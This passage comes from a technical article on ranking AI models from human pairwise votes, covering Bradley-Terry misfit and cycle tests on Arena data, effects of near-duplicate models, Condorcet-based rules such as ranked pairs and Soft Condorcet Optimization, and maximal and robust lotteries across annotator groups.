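where $n_{ij}$ is the number of votes on the pair. Whatever the best scores leave unexplained is the remainder. With three models and equal numbers of votes, the remainder on each pair is simply a third of the loop sum.

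| Pair | Log odds | Explained by scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.120 | −0.015 | 0.135 |
| B over C | 0.120 | −0.015 | 0.135 |
| C over A | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.135 |

The scores rank C first, B second and A last, with less than 3 Elo points between adjacent models. They predict that A wins 49.6% of votes against B, but A actually won 53%. The predictions for the other two pairs are also off by about 3.4 percentage points.

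The cyclic share is the sum of the squared remainders divided by the sum of the squared log odds. It is 98% here because the three models are almost equally popular overall. Among people under 40 it is 19%, even though the loop sum is larger, because A's general popularity accounts for most of the results.

With more models, many loops overlap. The number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of models, plus one. If every pair has votes, checking all sets of three models is enough. Otherwise, those checks can miss a misfit in a longer loop. For example, suppose people compared A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D. No set of three is complete, so the analyst has to add up the log odds around the loop of four.

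### Comparing the remainder with simulated votes

Random variation alone leaves some remainder, so the analyst needs to know how much to expect. Simulation provides the answer:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to the real votes.
2. For each pair, simulate as many votes as people really cast, using the fitted win rates.
3. Split the simulated log odds in the same way and record the cyclic share.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.

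The p-value is the fraction of simulations with a cyclic share at least as large as the observed one. When a pair has few votes, the analyst can smooth the counts by adding half a vote to each side, which keeps the log odds finite.

With only three models, testing the loop sum itself is simpler. For closely matched models with $n$ votes on each pair, its standard error is about $\sqrt{12/n}$. With 100 votes per pair that is 0.35, so a loop sum of 0.405 could easily arise by chance. Detecting a loop sum of that size 80% of the time takes about 580 votes on each pair, or 1,740 in total.

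Showing that the majorities themselves form a cycle takes many more votes, because all three winning shares must be significantly above 50%. For the last column below, each pair has its own one-sided test at the 5% significance level, and all three tests must succeed.

| Votes on each pair | Chance of showing that no scores fit | Chance of showing a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | under 1% |
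| 300 | 52% | 3% |
| 580 | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 30% |
| 2,400 | nearly 100% | 81% |

These figures assume independent votes. If the same people vote repeatedly, the study needs more.

A test that finds no cycle doesn't show that a ranking exists, since there may be too few votes to detect a cycle. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead starts by assuming that no ranking, even one with ties, agrees with all the majorities. The test rejects this assumption, and so supports a ranking, only if the votes are far enough from every possible cycle.

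If group 1 has half the weight in the two-group example, A beats B and B beats C with 60% of the votes each, and A beats C with 54.9%. The closest cycle would require C to at least tie with A. Toyoda's statistic is about $4n \times 0.049^2$ here and must exceed 4.23 to rule out a cycle, which takes about 450 votes on each pair. Toyoda checked the test only on simulated data, and it requires the same number of votes on every pair, which leaderboards rarely have.

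### The test on Arena votes

Xing ran the simulation test on 57,477 Arena votes covering 64 models, after dropping ties, which were 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The largest connected set that remained had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Those pairs form 43 independent loops.

The cyclic share was 4.2%. In 2,000 simulations from the fitted scores, it averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% one time in twenty. The p-value for the observed share was 0.008. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit of the scores with that of each pair's observed win rate, gave almost the same p-value, 0.007.

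No single triangle of models stood out. The most extreme loop sum was about three standard errors from zero, which isn't surprising among so many triangles. With an average of 203 votes per pair, even a loop as cyclic as the two-group example would reach significance only about 38% of the time. The overall test can succeed where tests of single triangles fail because it adds up small departures from zero across all the loops.

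The result depends partly on which pairs are included and how ties are counted. The p-value was 0.046 with a minimum of 50 votes per pair and 0.008 with a minimum of 200. Counting each tie as half a win for both models raised the p-value to 0.06, and also including pairs with few votes made the result clearly insignificant. Half-wins pull every result towards 50–50, which shrinks both the cyclic and non-cyclic parts.

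The misfit is also small. After a rough correction for noise, Xing estimates that the best scores lose 0.0013 bits of information per vote. For closely matched models, this means predicted win rates are typically off by about 2 percentage points.

Another reason for caution is that the simulation treats votes as independent. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that results in a larger set of Arena votes varied 1.71 times as much as independent votes would. If the noise in Xing's data were greater by the same factor, chance alone would produce a cyclic share of about 4.2%, the same as Xing observed. That factor probably overstates the noise, because it also includes real departures from the fitted model.

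An analyst with annotator identifiers could settle this by randomly splitting the annotators in half and calculating the remainder for each half. A real misfit should affect the same pairs in the same direction in both halves, while one person's repeated votes should not.

If the p-value is right, no single set of scores generated these votes. That doesn't establish that any three models form a majority cycle, or that groups of annotators with different preferences caused the misfit. The paper's preferred explanation is that people overlook differences that are hard to see, but Xing points out that combining votes across people and prompts could produce the same pattern.

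Another way to check whether scores are adequate is to test how well they predict new votes. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), a study of AI judges, compares the Bradley-Terry model's predictions with each pair's own past win rate. If the past win rate predicts held-out votes better, the scores are probably missing something. Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models able to represent cycles predicted held-out Arena votes hardly any better than ordinary scores did. A cyclic component may therefore exist but make little practical difference.

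### Similar models as a rival explanation

Scores can also fail because people compare similar models differently from dissimilar ones. When two answers are almost the same, people vote on the few details that differ, so the better model wins more consistently than expected from its general popularity.

Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They multiplied the score gap for related models by a factor $k$:

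$$\ell_{ij} = k_{ij}(\xi_i - \xi_j),$$

with $k = 1$ for unrelated models. The estimated factor was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 pointed the same way.

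A loop sum can differ from zero even if all annotators have the same preferences, because score differences can be scaled by a larger factor for some pairs of models than for others. Suppose two versions of a model have scores of 0.3 and 0.1, and an unrelated model has a score of 0. If the difference between the two versions is multiplied by 1.37 and the other differences are unchanged, the loop sum is 0.274 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.074.

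However, a larger factor makes a win more decisive without changing who wins, so similarity of this kind can't produce a majority cycle. A well-established cycle would therefore rule out similarity as the whole explanation. Xing's result does not rule it out, and the triangles with the largest loop sums in Xing's data included closely related models, such as two versions of GPT-4.

Differences between people could also explain the pattern among related models. If some annotators like a feature that both versions share and others dislike it, their disagreement affects comparisons with other models but largely cancels out between the two versions. Bakshi and colleagues say Arena's data cannot distinguish this explanation from an effect of similarity on individual votes.

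### Testing whether groups are the cause

An analyst who has group labels can check whether the remainder disappears within each group. In the two-group example, the loop sum is 0.405 for the pooled votes and zero within each group.

This check needs care because groups have fewer votes than the pool. Suppose each pair has 1,000 votes and group 1 casts 400 of them. Group 1 prefers A to C so strongly that C would get only about one of its 400 votes, so the standard error of the group's loop sum would be about 1. A result near zero would then be weak evidence that the true sum is zero.

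The analyst can make better use of the votes by fitting separate scores to each group, predicting that group's win rates, and averaging the predictions, weighted by each group's share of the votes on each pair. If the groups explain the misfit, votes simulated from this average should have about the same cyclic remainder as the real pool. In the example, the predicted loop sum would be close to 0.405. If the real remainder is much larger than the simulated ones, something else must be contributing, such as differences between tasks or smaller groups within the groups.

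Another test randomly shuffles the group labels among the votes on each pair, keeping the votes themselves and the number from each group unchanged. Each shuffled group then resembles a smaller copy of the pool. With 1,000 votes per pair in the example, the likelihood-ratio statistic for the misfit within groups would average about 2 with the real labels and about 16 with shuffled ones. If the real labels leave less misfit than nearly all the shuffles, the division into groups helps to explain the cyclic pattern.

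The analyst has to shuffle labels only within pairs, because moving them between pairs would change the mix of groups judging each pair, which can itself create a cycle. To check whether differences in that mix caused the observed cycle, the analyst can reweight the votes so that every pair has the same mix and see whether the loop sum falls to zero. If annotators vote more than once, the shuffle should move each person's votes together.

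Groups can disagree without causing the misfit. Separate scores for each group may predict votes better but leave the remainder within groups as large as before. Even a clear result wouldn't prove that the trait used to label the groups is responsible, because groups may also write different prompts. The analyst should therefore repeat the tests with task labels.

No published study appears to have run these tests on human votes divided by annotator group. In the closest test, Bakshi and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and scored each model separately on each topic. If differences between topics had caused the unusually decisive results among related models, those results should have become less unusual. Instead, the factor for versions of the same model rose from 1.24 to 1.46 in the 2025 votes. Such broad topics could still hide differences between prompts, and the test doesn't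 address differences between people.

HUMAINE's votes come with group labels, so they would allow a direct test. The dataset averages only about 63 comparisons per pair of models, including ties. That is too few to confirm most individual cycles, but it may be enough for a test that combines all the loops.

### Estimating the cyclic part directly

Bayesian models can estimate how cyclic the preferences are, instead of giving only a yes-or-no verdict. Okahara and colleagues write the log odds for each pair as

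$$\ell_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + x_{ij}\beta + c_{ij},$$

where $s_i$ is a model's score, $x_{ij}$ is some measured feature of the match-up, $\beta$ is its effect and $c_{ij}$ is the remaining cyclic part. A feature that each model has on its own, such as its average answer length, can only shift the scores. To explain a cycle, the feature must depend on the particular pair, such as how much longer one model's answers were on the prompts that both answered.

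The method starts by assuming that most of the cyclic part is close to zero, but allows a few large values when the votes support them. It produces a range of plausible values for each part and the probability that the true majorities are consistent with a ranking. An organisation could report, for example, a 70% probability that a consistent ranking exists, which is more informative than reporting that a test did not reject one.

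Okahara and colleagues applied the method to dominance contests between animals. It uses only the total result for each pair, so it cannot account for which annotator cast each vote. An analyst could fit it to each group separately and compare the cyclic parts with the one estimated from the pooled votes, or extend it to estimate all the groups jointly.

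## Producing a single ranking from groups that disagree

In the two-group example, where group 1 casts 40% of the votes, A beats B with 53%, B beats C with 53% and C beats A with 54.1%, so no ranking can match all three majorities. An organisation that still wants to publish a single ranking has to decide which majorities to overrule, and the available rules produce different rankings.

### Average win rates

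The Bradley-Terry model produces scores even when no scores fit the votes. If every pair of AI models has the same number of votes, it ranks them by average win rate, because the fitted scores reproduce each AI model's total wins and a higher score means more predicted wins. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter prefers it to another, produces the same ranking.

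In the example, C's average win rate is 50.6%, B's is 50.0% and A's is 49.4%. The fit therefore ranks the models C, B, A, with C about 5 Elo points above A. That order matches only one of the three majority preferences (C over A), although three other orders, such as C, A, B, match two.

The scores also don't show how the result depends on the group weights. When group 1's weight is between 35.7% and 44.6%, the majorities form a cycle, but the Bradley-Terry order just flips from C, B, A to A, B, C at 40.7%. A reader who saw only the scores could tell that the models were close, but not that the majorities formed a cycle.

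### Which pairs people judged

The fitted order can change with the number of votes on each pair even if every win rate stays the same, as it can with the votes of people under 40. The table shows the unweighted Bradley-Terry fit to the same three win rates.

| Share of votes | Order | Gap between first and second | Gap between second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third on each pair | C, B, A | 3 Elo points | 3 Elo points |
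| 80% on A against B, 10% on each other pair | A, C, B | 4 | 12 |
| 80% on B against C, 10% on each other pair | B, A, C | 12 | 4 |
| 80% on C against A, 10% on each other pair | C, B, A | 12 | 12 |

Any of the three models can come first, depending on how the votes are divided among the pairs. Xing proves that when models are closely matched, the fitted scores are approximately those that minimize the squared error in the log odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. If 80% of the votes compare A with B, the scores fit that pair closely, and nearly all the error falls on the other two pairs. A ranks first once more than about 52% of the votes compare it with B.

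If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, uneven sampling would make some scores less precise but wouldn't systematically change the order. Arena (2026) usually shows models with equal probability, but shows new and leading ones more often. Its vote weighting, which Moondra and colleagues also use, corrects for this uneven sampling. In the example, the weighting restores the order C, B, A however the votes are spread.

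The weighted scores can still misrepresent particular match-ups. Weighting also can't supply results for pairs of models that were never compared. The order of a list that mixes retired and new models therefore depends on which comparisons were collected.

### Overlooking a Condorcet winner

Even with equal votes on every pair, a Bradley-Terry ranking can place another model above the Condorcet winner. In Xing's example, A gets about 60% of the votes against both B and C, while B gets about 88% against C. A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 64%. The fit puts B about 21 Elo points above A and predicts that B would get 53% of the votes against A, but B actually gets 40%.

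An option can even lose when most voters rank it first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red ranks higher by total wins, with seven of its ten comparisons to blue's six, because everyone prefers red to green.

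Whether this is a mistake depends on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing between A and B has little reason to care that B does better against C, especially if nobody would use C. For someone who wants to know how a model does against a typical rival, 64% is a better result than 60%. Leaderboard readers usually want to know which model people prefer, so ranking B first would mislead them.

The ranking also depends on how the analyst fits the scores. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) studies a method that uses a random walk over the AI models. At each step, the walk picks a rival to the current model at random and moves to it with the probability that the rival wins a vote between them. Models where the walk spends more time rank higher. This gives the same order as average win rates if votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the two orders can differ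 if they don't. The departure from Bradley-Terry needed for the orders to differ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of AI models.

In Xing's example, the two methods disagree. The walk spends 42.7% of its time at A and 42.3% at B, so it ranks A, the Condorcet winner, first. The walk doesn't always rank the Condorcet winner first. The example shows that two standard ways of fitting the same model can produce different winners from the same votes.

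### Near-copies of a model

A model's average win rate depends on which opponents it is compared with. If a company adds a second model that behaves exactly like B, every other model's result against B counts twice. In the two-group example, adding one such copy changes the order.

| Models on the list | A's average | B's average | C's average | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 49.4% | 50.0% | 50.6% | C, B, A |
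| With a copy of A | 49.6% | 49.0% | 51.7% | C, A, B |
| With a copy of B | 50.6% | 50.0% | 49.4% | A, B, C |
| With a copy of C | 48.3% | 51.0% | 50.4% | B, C, A |

Adding a copy of B to the ranking moves A from last place to first, because A beats both B and the copy. No annotator has changed a preference, and collecting more votes would not reverse the result.

Copies of a model can also distort predicted win rates without changing the order. Lanctot and colleagues (2023) give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each model, the fit predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction drops to 63%, because the many close results against B outweigh the one-sided result between A and C.

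*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can gain by submitting copies of its model, even when everyone has the same preferences and the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Each copy gets its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky score, which the paper calls the "lottery ticket" effect. If two companies have equally good models, each has a one in two chance of leading, but if one submits an identical copy, its chance rises to two in three. The effect matters on Arena because the top models are close. At the time of the study, the first-placed model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time.

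One proposal is to ask each company to rank its own models. If the fitted scores contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest score among them, so the company no longer benefits when a copy of one of its models scores high by luck. The most a company can then gain from submitting copies provably shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of votes per pair.

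That proof assumes all annotators share the same preferences, so it does not apply to the two-group example, where adding a copy changes the order no matter how many votes people cast. Removing old versions would help more, and Arena's policy allows it to retire a model when a newer one in the same series is available.

### Copeland and ranked pairs

Several voting rules always rank a Condorcet winner first. The simplest is the Copeland rule, which counts how many opponents each model beats by a majority. In Xing's example, A beats two models, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. In the two-group example, each model beats one other, so all three tie.

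Copeland's method counts a 50.1% majority the same as a 90% one, so a few votes on a closely matched pair can change the ranking. Adding a near-copy of a model can also change it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so all three tie. If a copy of B is added, A beats two models and C still beats only one, so A takes first place.

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, uses the size of the wins. The analyst sorts the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts them in that order, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the two-group example, the largest is C's 54.1% over A, so C must rank above A. The other two majorities are both exactly 53%, and the analyst can accept only one of them:

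- If A over B comes first, the ranking is C, A, B.
- If B over C comes first, the ranking is B, C, A.

The tie-break therefore decides whether B comes first or last. Real vote counts would rarely tie exactly, but a difference of one vote would decide B's place just as the tie-break does. With 1,000 votes on each pair, the standard error of the difference between two majorities is about 2.2 points, so even the order of 54.1% and 53% is uncertain, and chance could make any of the three majorities the smallest.

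Near-copies of a model affect ranked pairs less than they affect the average win rate. Adding a copy of B cannot move A into first place, because C's win over A is still the largest majority and the analyst accepts it first. But ranked pairs produces an order without scores, so readers can't tell how far apart two models are.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Another method, Kemeny-Young, picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest votes. If every pair gets the same number of votes, C > A > B and B > C > A tie in the two-group example. These are the same two rankings that ranked pairs can produce. An exact search has to consider up to $n!$ orders of $n$ models, which is impractical for a long leaderboard.

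Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, replace this search with a search for numerical ratings. If $N(a,b)$ is the number of votes for model $a$ over model $b$, the method chooses ratings $\theta$ within a fixed range, such as 0 to 100, that minimise

$$\sum_{a,b} N(a,b)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{(\theta_a - \theta_b)/\tau}}.$$

A vote for $a$ over $b$ adds almost 0 to the total if $a$ is rated much higher, one half if the ratings are equal, and almost 1 if $b$ is rated much higher. The total is therefore a smoothed count of the votes that the ranking contradicts, and $\tau$ controls the amount of smoothing.

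Soft Condorcet Optimization differs from Bradley-Terry in how it penalises large errors. When a vote prefers $a$ to $b$, Bradley-Terry's maximum likelihood fit applies a penalty of $\ln(1 + e^{-(\xi_a - \xi_b)})$, which keeps growing as the loser's score rises above the winner's. If the loser's score is 5 units higher, the penalty is about 5, whereas Soft Condorcet Optimization limits the penalty for any vote to at most 1.

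This limit is what guarantees first place to a Condorcet winner. For a model $c$ and any opponent $b$, the two terms for their match-up add up to

$$N(b,c) + \bigl[N(c,b) - N(b,c)\bigr]\frac{1}{1 + e^{(\theta_c - \theta_b)/\tau}}.$$

If $c$ beats every opponent, the expression in square brackets is always positive, so raising $c$'s rating always reduces the total. The best ratings therefore give $c$ the highest value allowed. In the colour example, the method ranks blue first, while Elo ranks red first.

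In the two-group example, the orders C, A, B and B, C, A tie for the lowest total. A computer that improves the ratings step by step could reach either, depending on where it starts and which votes it samples. Adding a copy of B makes A, B, C the best order, because contradicting C's one win over A now adds less to the total than contradicting two wins over C. Soft Condorcet Optimization is therefore not resistant to near-copies.

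It also isn't guaranteed to find the best answer. The Bradley-Terry likelihood has a single peak, but this total can have several low points, and a search may stop at one that isn't the lowest. In tests on elections, sports results and other rankings from the PrefLib archive, the step-by-step search ranked the Condorcet winner first in 92–100% of cases with up to 500 options and in 56% of cases with more than 500.

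Lanctot and colleagues also compared the method with other rules. On 865 PrefLib data sets with up to ten options, it ordered an average of 0 to 4.3% of pairs differently from Kemeny-Young, depending on the number of options. In simulated tournaments of 20 players, it came closest to the true ranking when at least 59% of the pairs had never met.

On 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, the method wrongly ordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in each held-out game, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland. A variant with a different penalty did slightly better, at 8.05, but it doesn't guarantee first place to a Condorcet winner and, like Elo, it ranked red above blue in the colour example. Better predictions are therefore not evidence that the guarantee helps. None of these tests used people's votes on AI models.

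### Reporting a cycle as one tier

An organisation can also leave the cycle unbroken and rank the models in tiers. It finds the top cycle, lists its models as the first tier, removes them, and repeats this for the next tier. In the two-group example, A, B and C share the first tier.

Tiers never contradict a majority between models in different tiers, and a copy of B would join B's tier. But one upset can merge many models into one tier. If each of 15 models beats every model below it, except that the last beats the first, all 15 form a single cycle and the leaderboard has only one tier.

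A tier can even include a model that everyone ranks below another model in the same tier. For example, if everyone in Condorcet's three equal groups ranks a new model D immediately below C, the groups' rankings become A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; and C, D, A, B. Everyone prefers C to D, but two of the three groups prefer D to A, two prefer A to B, and two prefer B to C. These preferences form a cycle, so all four models share the top tier.

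Readers also need to know why models share a tier. More votes may separate two models that Arena lists as tied, but not models in a genuine cycle. An organisation that publishes tiers should label these two kinds of tie differently and show the pairwise results within each cycle.

### The case for Bradley-Terry

The problems with Bradley-Terry are probably smaller on most leaderboards than in these deliberately extreme examples. On Arena, the win rates it predicts typically differ from the observed ones by about 2 percentage points. Bakshi and colleagues found that correcting for unusually decisive votes between related models moved no model by more than 8 Elo points or three places. The correlation between the original and corrected rankings was 0.9999.

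The method also works well when votes are sparse. For 15 models it estimates only 14 score differences, and it can use two models' results against others to compare them even if no one has voted on that pair. Copeland and ranked pairs require a winner for each pair, so the analyst must treat an unseen pair as tied or leave its result missing. In Bakshi and colleagues' tests, statistical models that allow for cycles were worse than ordinary scores at predicting votes on unseen pairs.

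Bradley-Terry is also easy to compute and check. LMArena's published code calculates confidence intervals with a direct formula instead of refitting the model to thousands of resampled data sets. This and other improvements made the code over 30 times faster than the previous version.

The confidence intervals help even in the two-group example. With 1,000 votes on each pair, the standard error of the difference between C and A is about 9 Elo points, so C's lead of 5 points is well within the margin of error. The lead would become statistically significant at about 11,600 votes per pair. Until then, a careful reader would treat the three models as tied, which is close to what they would conclude from a report of the cycle. But the intervals measure only sampling error. With enough votes, they would show a clear order of C, B, A, even though that order contradicts two of the three majorities.

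Another advantage of average win rates is that a model with the highest average win rate in every group also has the highest in the pool, whatever the groups' weights, as long as each group's weight is the same for all pairs. Lanctot and colleagues (2023) call this property population consistency and note that no rule that always returns a definite result can both satisfy it and guarantee that a Condorcet winner ranks first.

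For example, suppose two groups of equal size vote as follows:

| Pair | Group X | Group Y | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share against B | 65% | 51% | 58% |
| C's share against A | 55% | 49% | 52% |
| C's share against B | 40% | 80% | 60% |

In group X, the majorities form a cycle, and ranked pairs puts A first by dropping the smallest majority, C's win over A. In group Y, A narrowly beats both rivals and again comes first. But when the two groups' votes are pooled, C beats both rivals, so any rule that always ranks a Condorcet winner first must choose C. An organisation that used ranked pairs would have to explain why A came first in both groups but second overall.

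Theoretical work on training language models offers further support. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers often fit a Bradley-Terry model to people's choices between answers, then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that this can produce a model almost as useful on average as the best possible one, even when users have diverse preferences. The result requires the training answers to resemble those the model produced before RLHF, and it concerns average usefulness, so the model could still serve a minority of users badly.

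*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting scores always finds any Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other, if each pair of answers has exactly one vote. The Condorcet winner has then won all its votes, so no other answer can have a higher average win rate.

Xiao and colleagues argue that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice, since developers usually pay for only one judgement per comparison. They call the benefit "largely incidental" because it comes from saving money. The guarantee also covers only the votes in the data, whose majorities may differ from those in the population. If each pair in Xing's example received a single vote, A would win both of its comparisons only 36% of the time, and B would win both of its comparisons 35% of the time.

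A leaderboard collects many votes per pair, so it doesn't meet the condition. Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing each pair's votes with a single win for the model that got the majority before fitting the scores. A model's total wins then equal the number of opponents it beats, so the fit gives the same order as Copeland. This restores the guarantee for Condorcet winners but discards the size of each majority.

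If the organisation is choosing between two particular models, it can avoid most of these difficulties by comparing them directly. Bakshi and colleagues estimate from simulations that about 260 direct votes are enough to measure the win rate between two related models to within about 3 percentage points. Inferring the win rate from votes against other opponents leaves an error of about 2.5 points however many people vote, because the error comes from the scoring model itself.

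Changing the ranking rule cannot recover information that the pairwise totals lack. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two electorates with identical pairwise results. Bradley-Terry, Copeland, ranked pairs and Soft Condorcet Optimization all give both electorates the same ranking, but its top three models suit everyone in one electorate and fail 40% of the other.

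## Choosing a set of models instead of a ranking

No order of A, B and C agrees with all three majorities in the two-group example. An organisation that doesn't need an order can publish a set of models instead, and can also state how much weight each should get.

### Maximal lotteries

In a two-player game, each player secretly names a model, and a randomly chosen annotator votes between the two. If one player always names A, the other can name C and win 54.1% of the time. B beats C and A beats B, so an opponent can exploit any predictable choice, as in rock, paper, scissors. The safest strategy is to choose at random with the right probabilities, which are called a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* traces the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

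If $p_i$ is the probability of choosing model $i$ and $M$ is the pooled margin matrix, a maximal lottery solves

$$\max_p \min_j \sum_i p_i M_{ij}.$$

The sum is the lottery's expected margin over model $j$, and the minimum is its margin against its toughest opponent. The best achievable minimum is always zero, because both players face the same game and so neither has an advantage. A maximal lottery therefore wins at least 50% of votes in expectation against any model, if drawing the same model twice counts as half a win. Linear programming can find a maximal lottery quickly. Halpern and colleagues note that there is only one, except in special cases with ties.

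In the two-group example, the pooled margins are 0.06 for A over B, 0.06 for B over C and 0.082 for C over A. The lottery breaks even against each model when

$$0.082\,p_C = 0.06\,p_B, \qquad 0.06\,p_A = 0.06\,p_C, \qquad 0.06\,p_B = 0.082\,p_A.$$

So A and C get equal probabilities of about 30%, and B gets about 1.37 times as much, or about 41%.

B gets the highest probability even though C has the highest average win rate. In a cycle of three models, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, and the largest margin here is C's over A. The probabilities therefore don't measure quality, so sorting the models by them would not produce a sensible ranking.

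Maximal lotteries avoid several problems that affect rankings. If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always picks it. Adding a copy of B moved A from last to first by average win rate, but in the lottery the copy would share B's 41% and the probabilities of A and C would stay the same. The lottery can also exclude a model that is in the top tier only because of a long cycle, such as D, which everyone ranked below C.

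Maximal lotteries also have the population consistency that ranked pairs lacks. If the same lottery is maximal in two groups, it is maximal in any mixture of them. In the example of groups X and Y, the maximal lottery gives A 33%, B 17% and C 50% in group X, and A 100% in group Y. These lotteries differ, so choosing C from the pooled votes doesn't violate population consistency.

### Small changes in the group weights

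A maximal lottery uses only the pooled margins, so it inherits their dependence on who voted. Khalaf and colleagues show that it can change sharply when the mix of groups shifts slightly. In the two-group example, moving group 1's weight from 35% to 45% takes the lottery through very different results:

| Weight of group 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 36% | 2% | 95% | 2% |
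| 38% | 18% | 65% | 18% |
| 40% | 30% | 41% | 30% |
| 42% | 40% | 21% | 40% |
| 44% | 48% | 4% | 48% |
| 45% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Almost all the probability moves from C to B between 35% and 36%. At 35%, C beats both A and B. At 36%, B has just overtaken C, while C still beats A comfortably. The 50% guarantee holds at every weight, but only for the pool with exactly that weight.

The guarantee also doesn't cover either group separately. At a weight of 40%, the lottery wins only 17% of group 1's votes against A, because group 1 nearly always prefers A and the lottery chooses another model 70% of the time. It wins 28% of group 2's votes against C.

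### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the lottery that does best under the least favourable group weights. If $W$ is the set of weights that the analyst considers possible, a robust lottery solves

$$\max_p \min_{w \in W} \min_j \sum_i p_i M_{ij}(w).$$

If the analyst allows every weighting, the worst case is always one of the groups on its own, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component. The two-group example then has two binding conditions. In group 1, the lottery does worst against A, with a margin of $-0.9p_B - 0.994p_C$. In group 2, it does worst against C, with a margin of $-0.8p_A - 0.5p_B$.

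If B gets no weight, the two margins are equal when $0.994p_C = 0.8p_A$, so A gets about 55% and C about 45%. Both margins are then −0.443, which is a win rate of 28%. Giving B weight can't improve on this, because each unit of probability on B lowers the margin by 0.9 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2, while the same unit split between A and C in these proportions lowers each margin by only 0.443.

For each choice, the table gives the win rate against its toughest opponent. A copy of a single model counts as one of its opponents, so no entry can exceed 50%.

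| Choice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Pooled votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 50% | 10% | 46% |
| B only | 5% | 25% | 47% |
| C only | 0.3% | 50% | 47% |
| Maximal lottery (30% A, 41% B, 30% C) | 17% | 28% | 50% |
| Robust lottery (55% A, 45% C) | 28% | 28% | 48% |

The robust lottery raises the guarantee in the worse-off group from 17% to 28%. It lowers the guarantee by about 0.1 percentage points in group 2 and about 2.3 points in the pool. Both groups ranked B second, but each strongly prefers its first choice to B, which makes B a weaker compromise than it might seem.

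An analyst who doesn't want to allow every weighting can set a radius $\rho$, the largest share of the total weight that may move between groups. A radius of 0 gives the maximal lottery, and a radius of 1 allows any weights. With $\rho = 0.1$ in the example, group 1's weight can be anywhere from 30% to 50%, and the robust lottery is 28% A, 6% B and 66% C. Its guarantee is 46.1%, compared with 44.5% for the maximal lottery over the same range. C gets most of the probability at this radius, but A gets most of it when every weighting is allowed. The analyst therefore needs a reason for choosing a particular radius, and can't get one from the votes alone.

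Some conclusions hold at every radius. A model that beats every rival in every group gets all the probability. A model that does worse than another against every opponent in every group gets none. Adding an inferior version of a model doesn't change its rivals' probabilities, so a company can't push competitors out by submitting old versions. But robust lotteries, unlike maximal lotteries, aren't consistent. The same lottery can be the robust choice for two sets of group weights but not for a mixture of them, because the least favourable weights change.

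### Results on Arena and HUMAINE votes

Khalaf and colleagues calculated both kinds of lottery for 23 models from Arena votes, which they grouped by the language of the prompt. The maximal lottery put everything on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means that this model beat or tied all 22 others in the pooled votes. There was no cycle at the top of the ranking. The robust lottery still spread its weight over four models when it allowed any mix of the four languages, according to the weights that Khalaf and colleagues gave in January 2026:

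| Model | Maximal lottery | Robust lottery | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 36.3% | $1.25 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 29.7% | $0.28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 0% | 27.4% | $0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 6.7% | $15.00 |

At these prices, the robust lottery costs an average of about $1.61 per million input tokens. Opus 4 accounts for about a dollar of that, although it gets only 6.7% of the weight. Because the calculation is a linear program, an organisation can also limit average cost or response time, or require a minimum benchmark score. Khalaf and colleagues found that robust lotteries had much better worst-group win rates than maximal lotteries across the range of budgets.

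Khalaf and colleagues fitted the lotteries to 80% of the votes and measured win rates on the other 20%, repeating this on 200 resampled data sets. As the radius grew, the worst-off group's win rate rose on both Arena and HUMAINE, where they grouped people by ethnicity. The best-served groups' win rates fell slightly, a loss they call modest and plot but don't give a number for.

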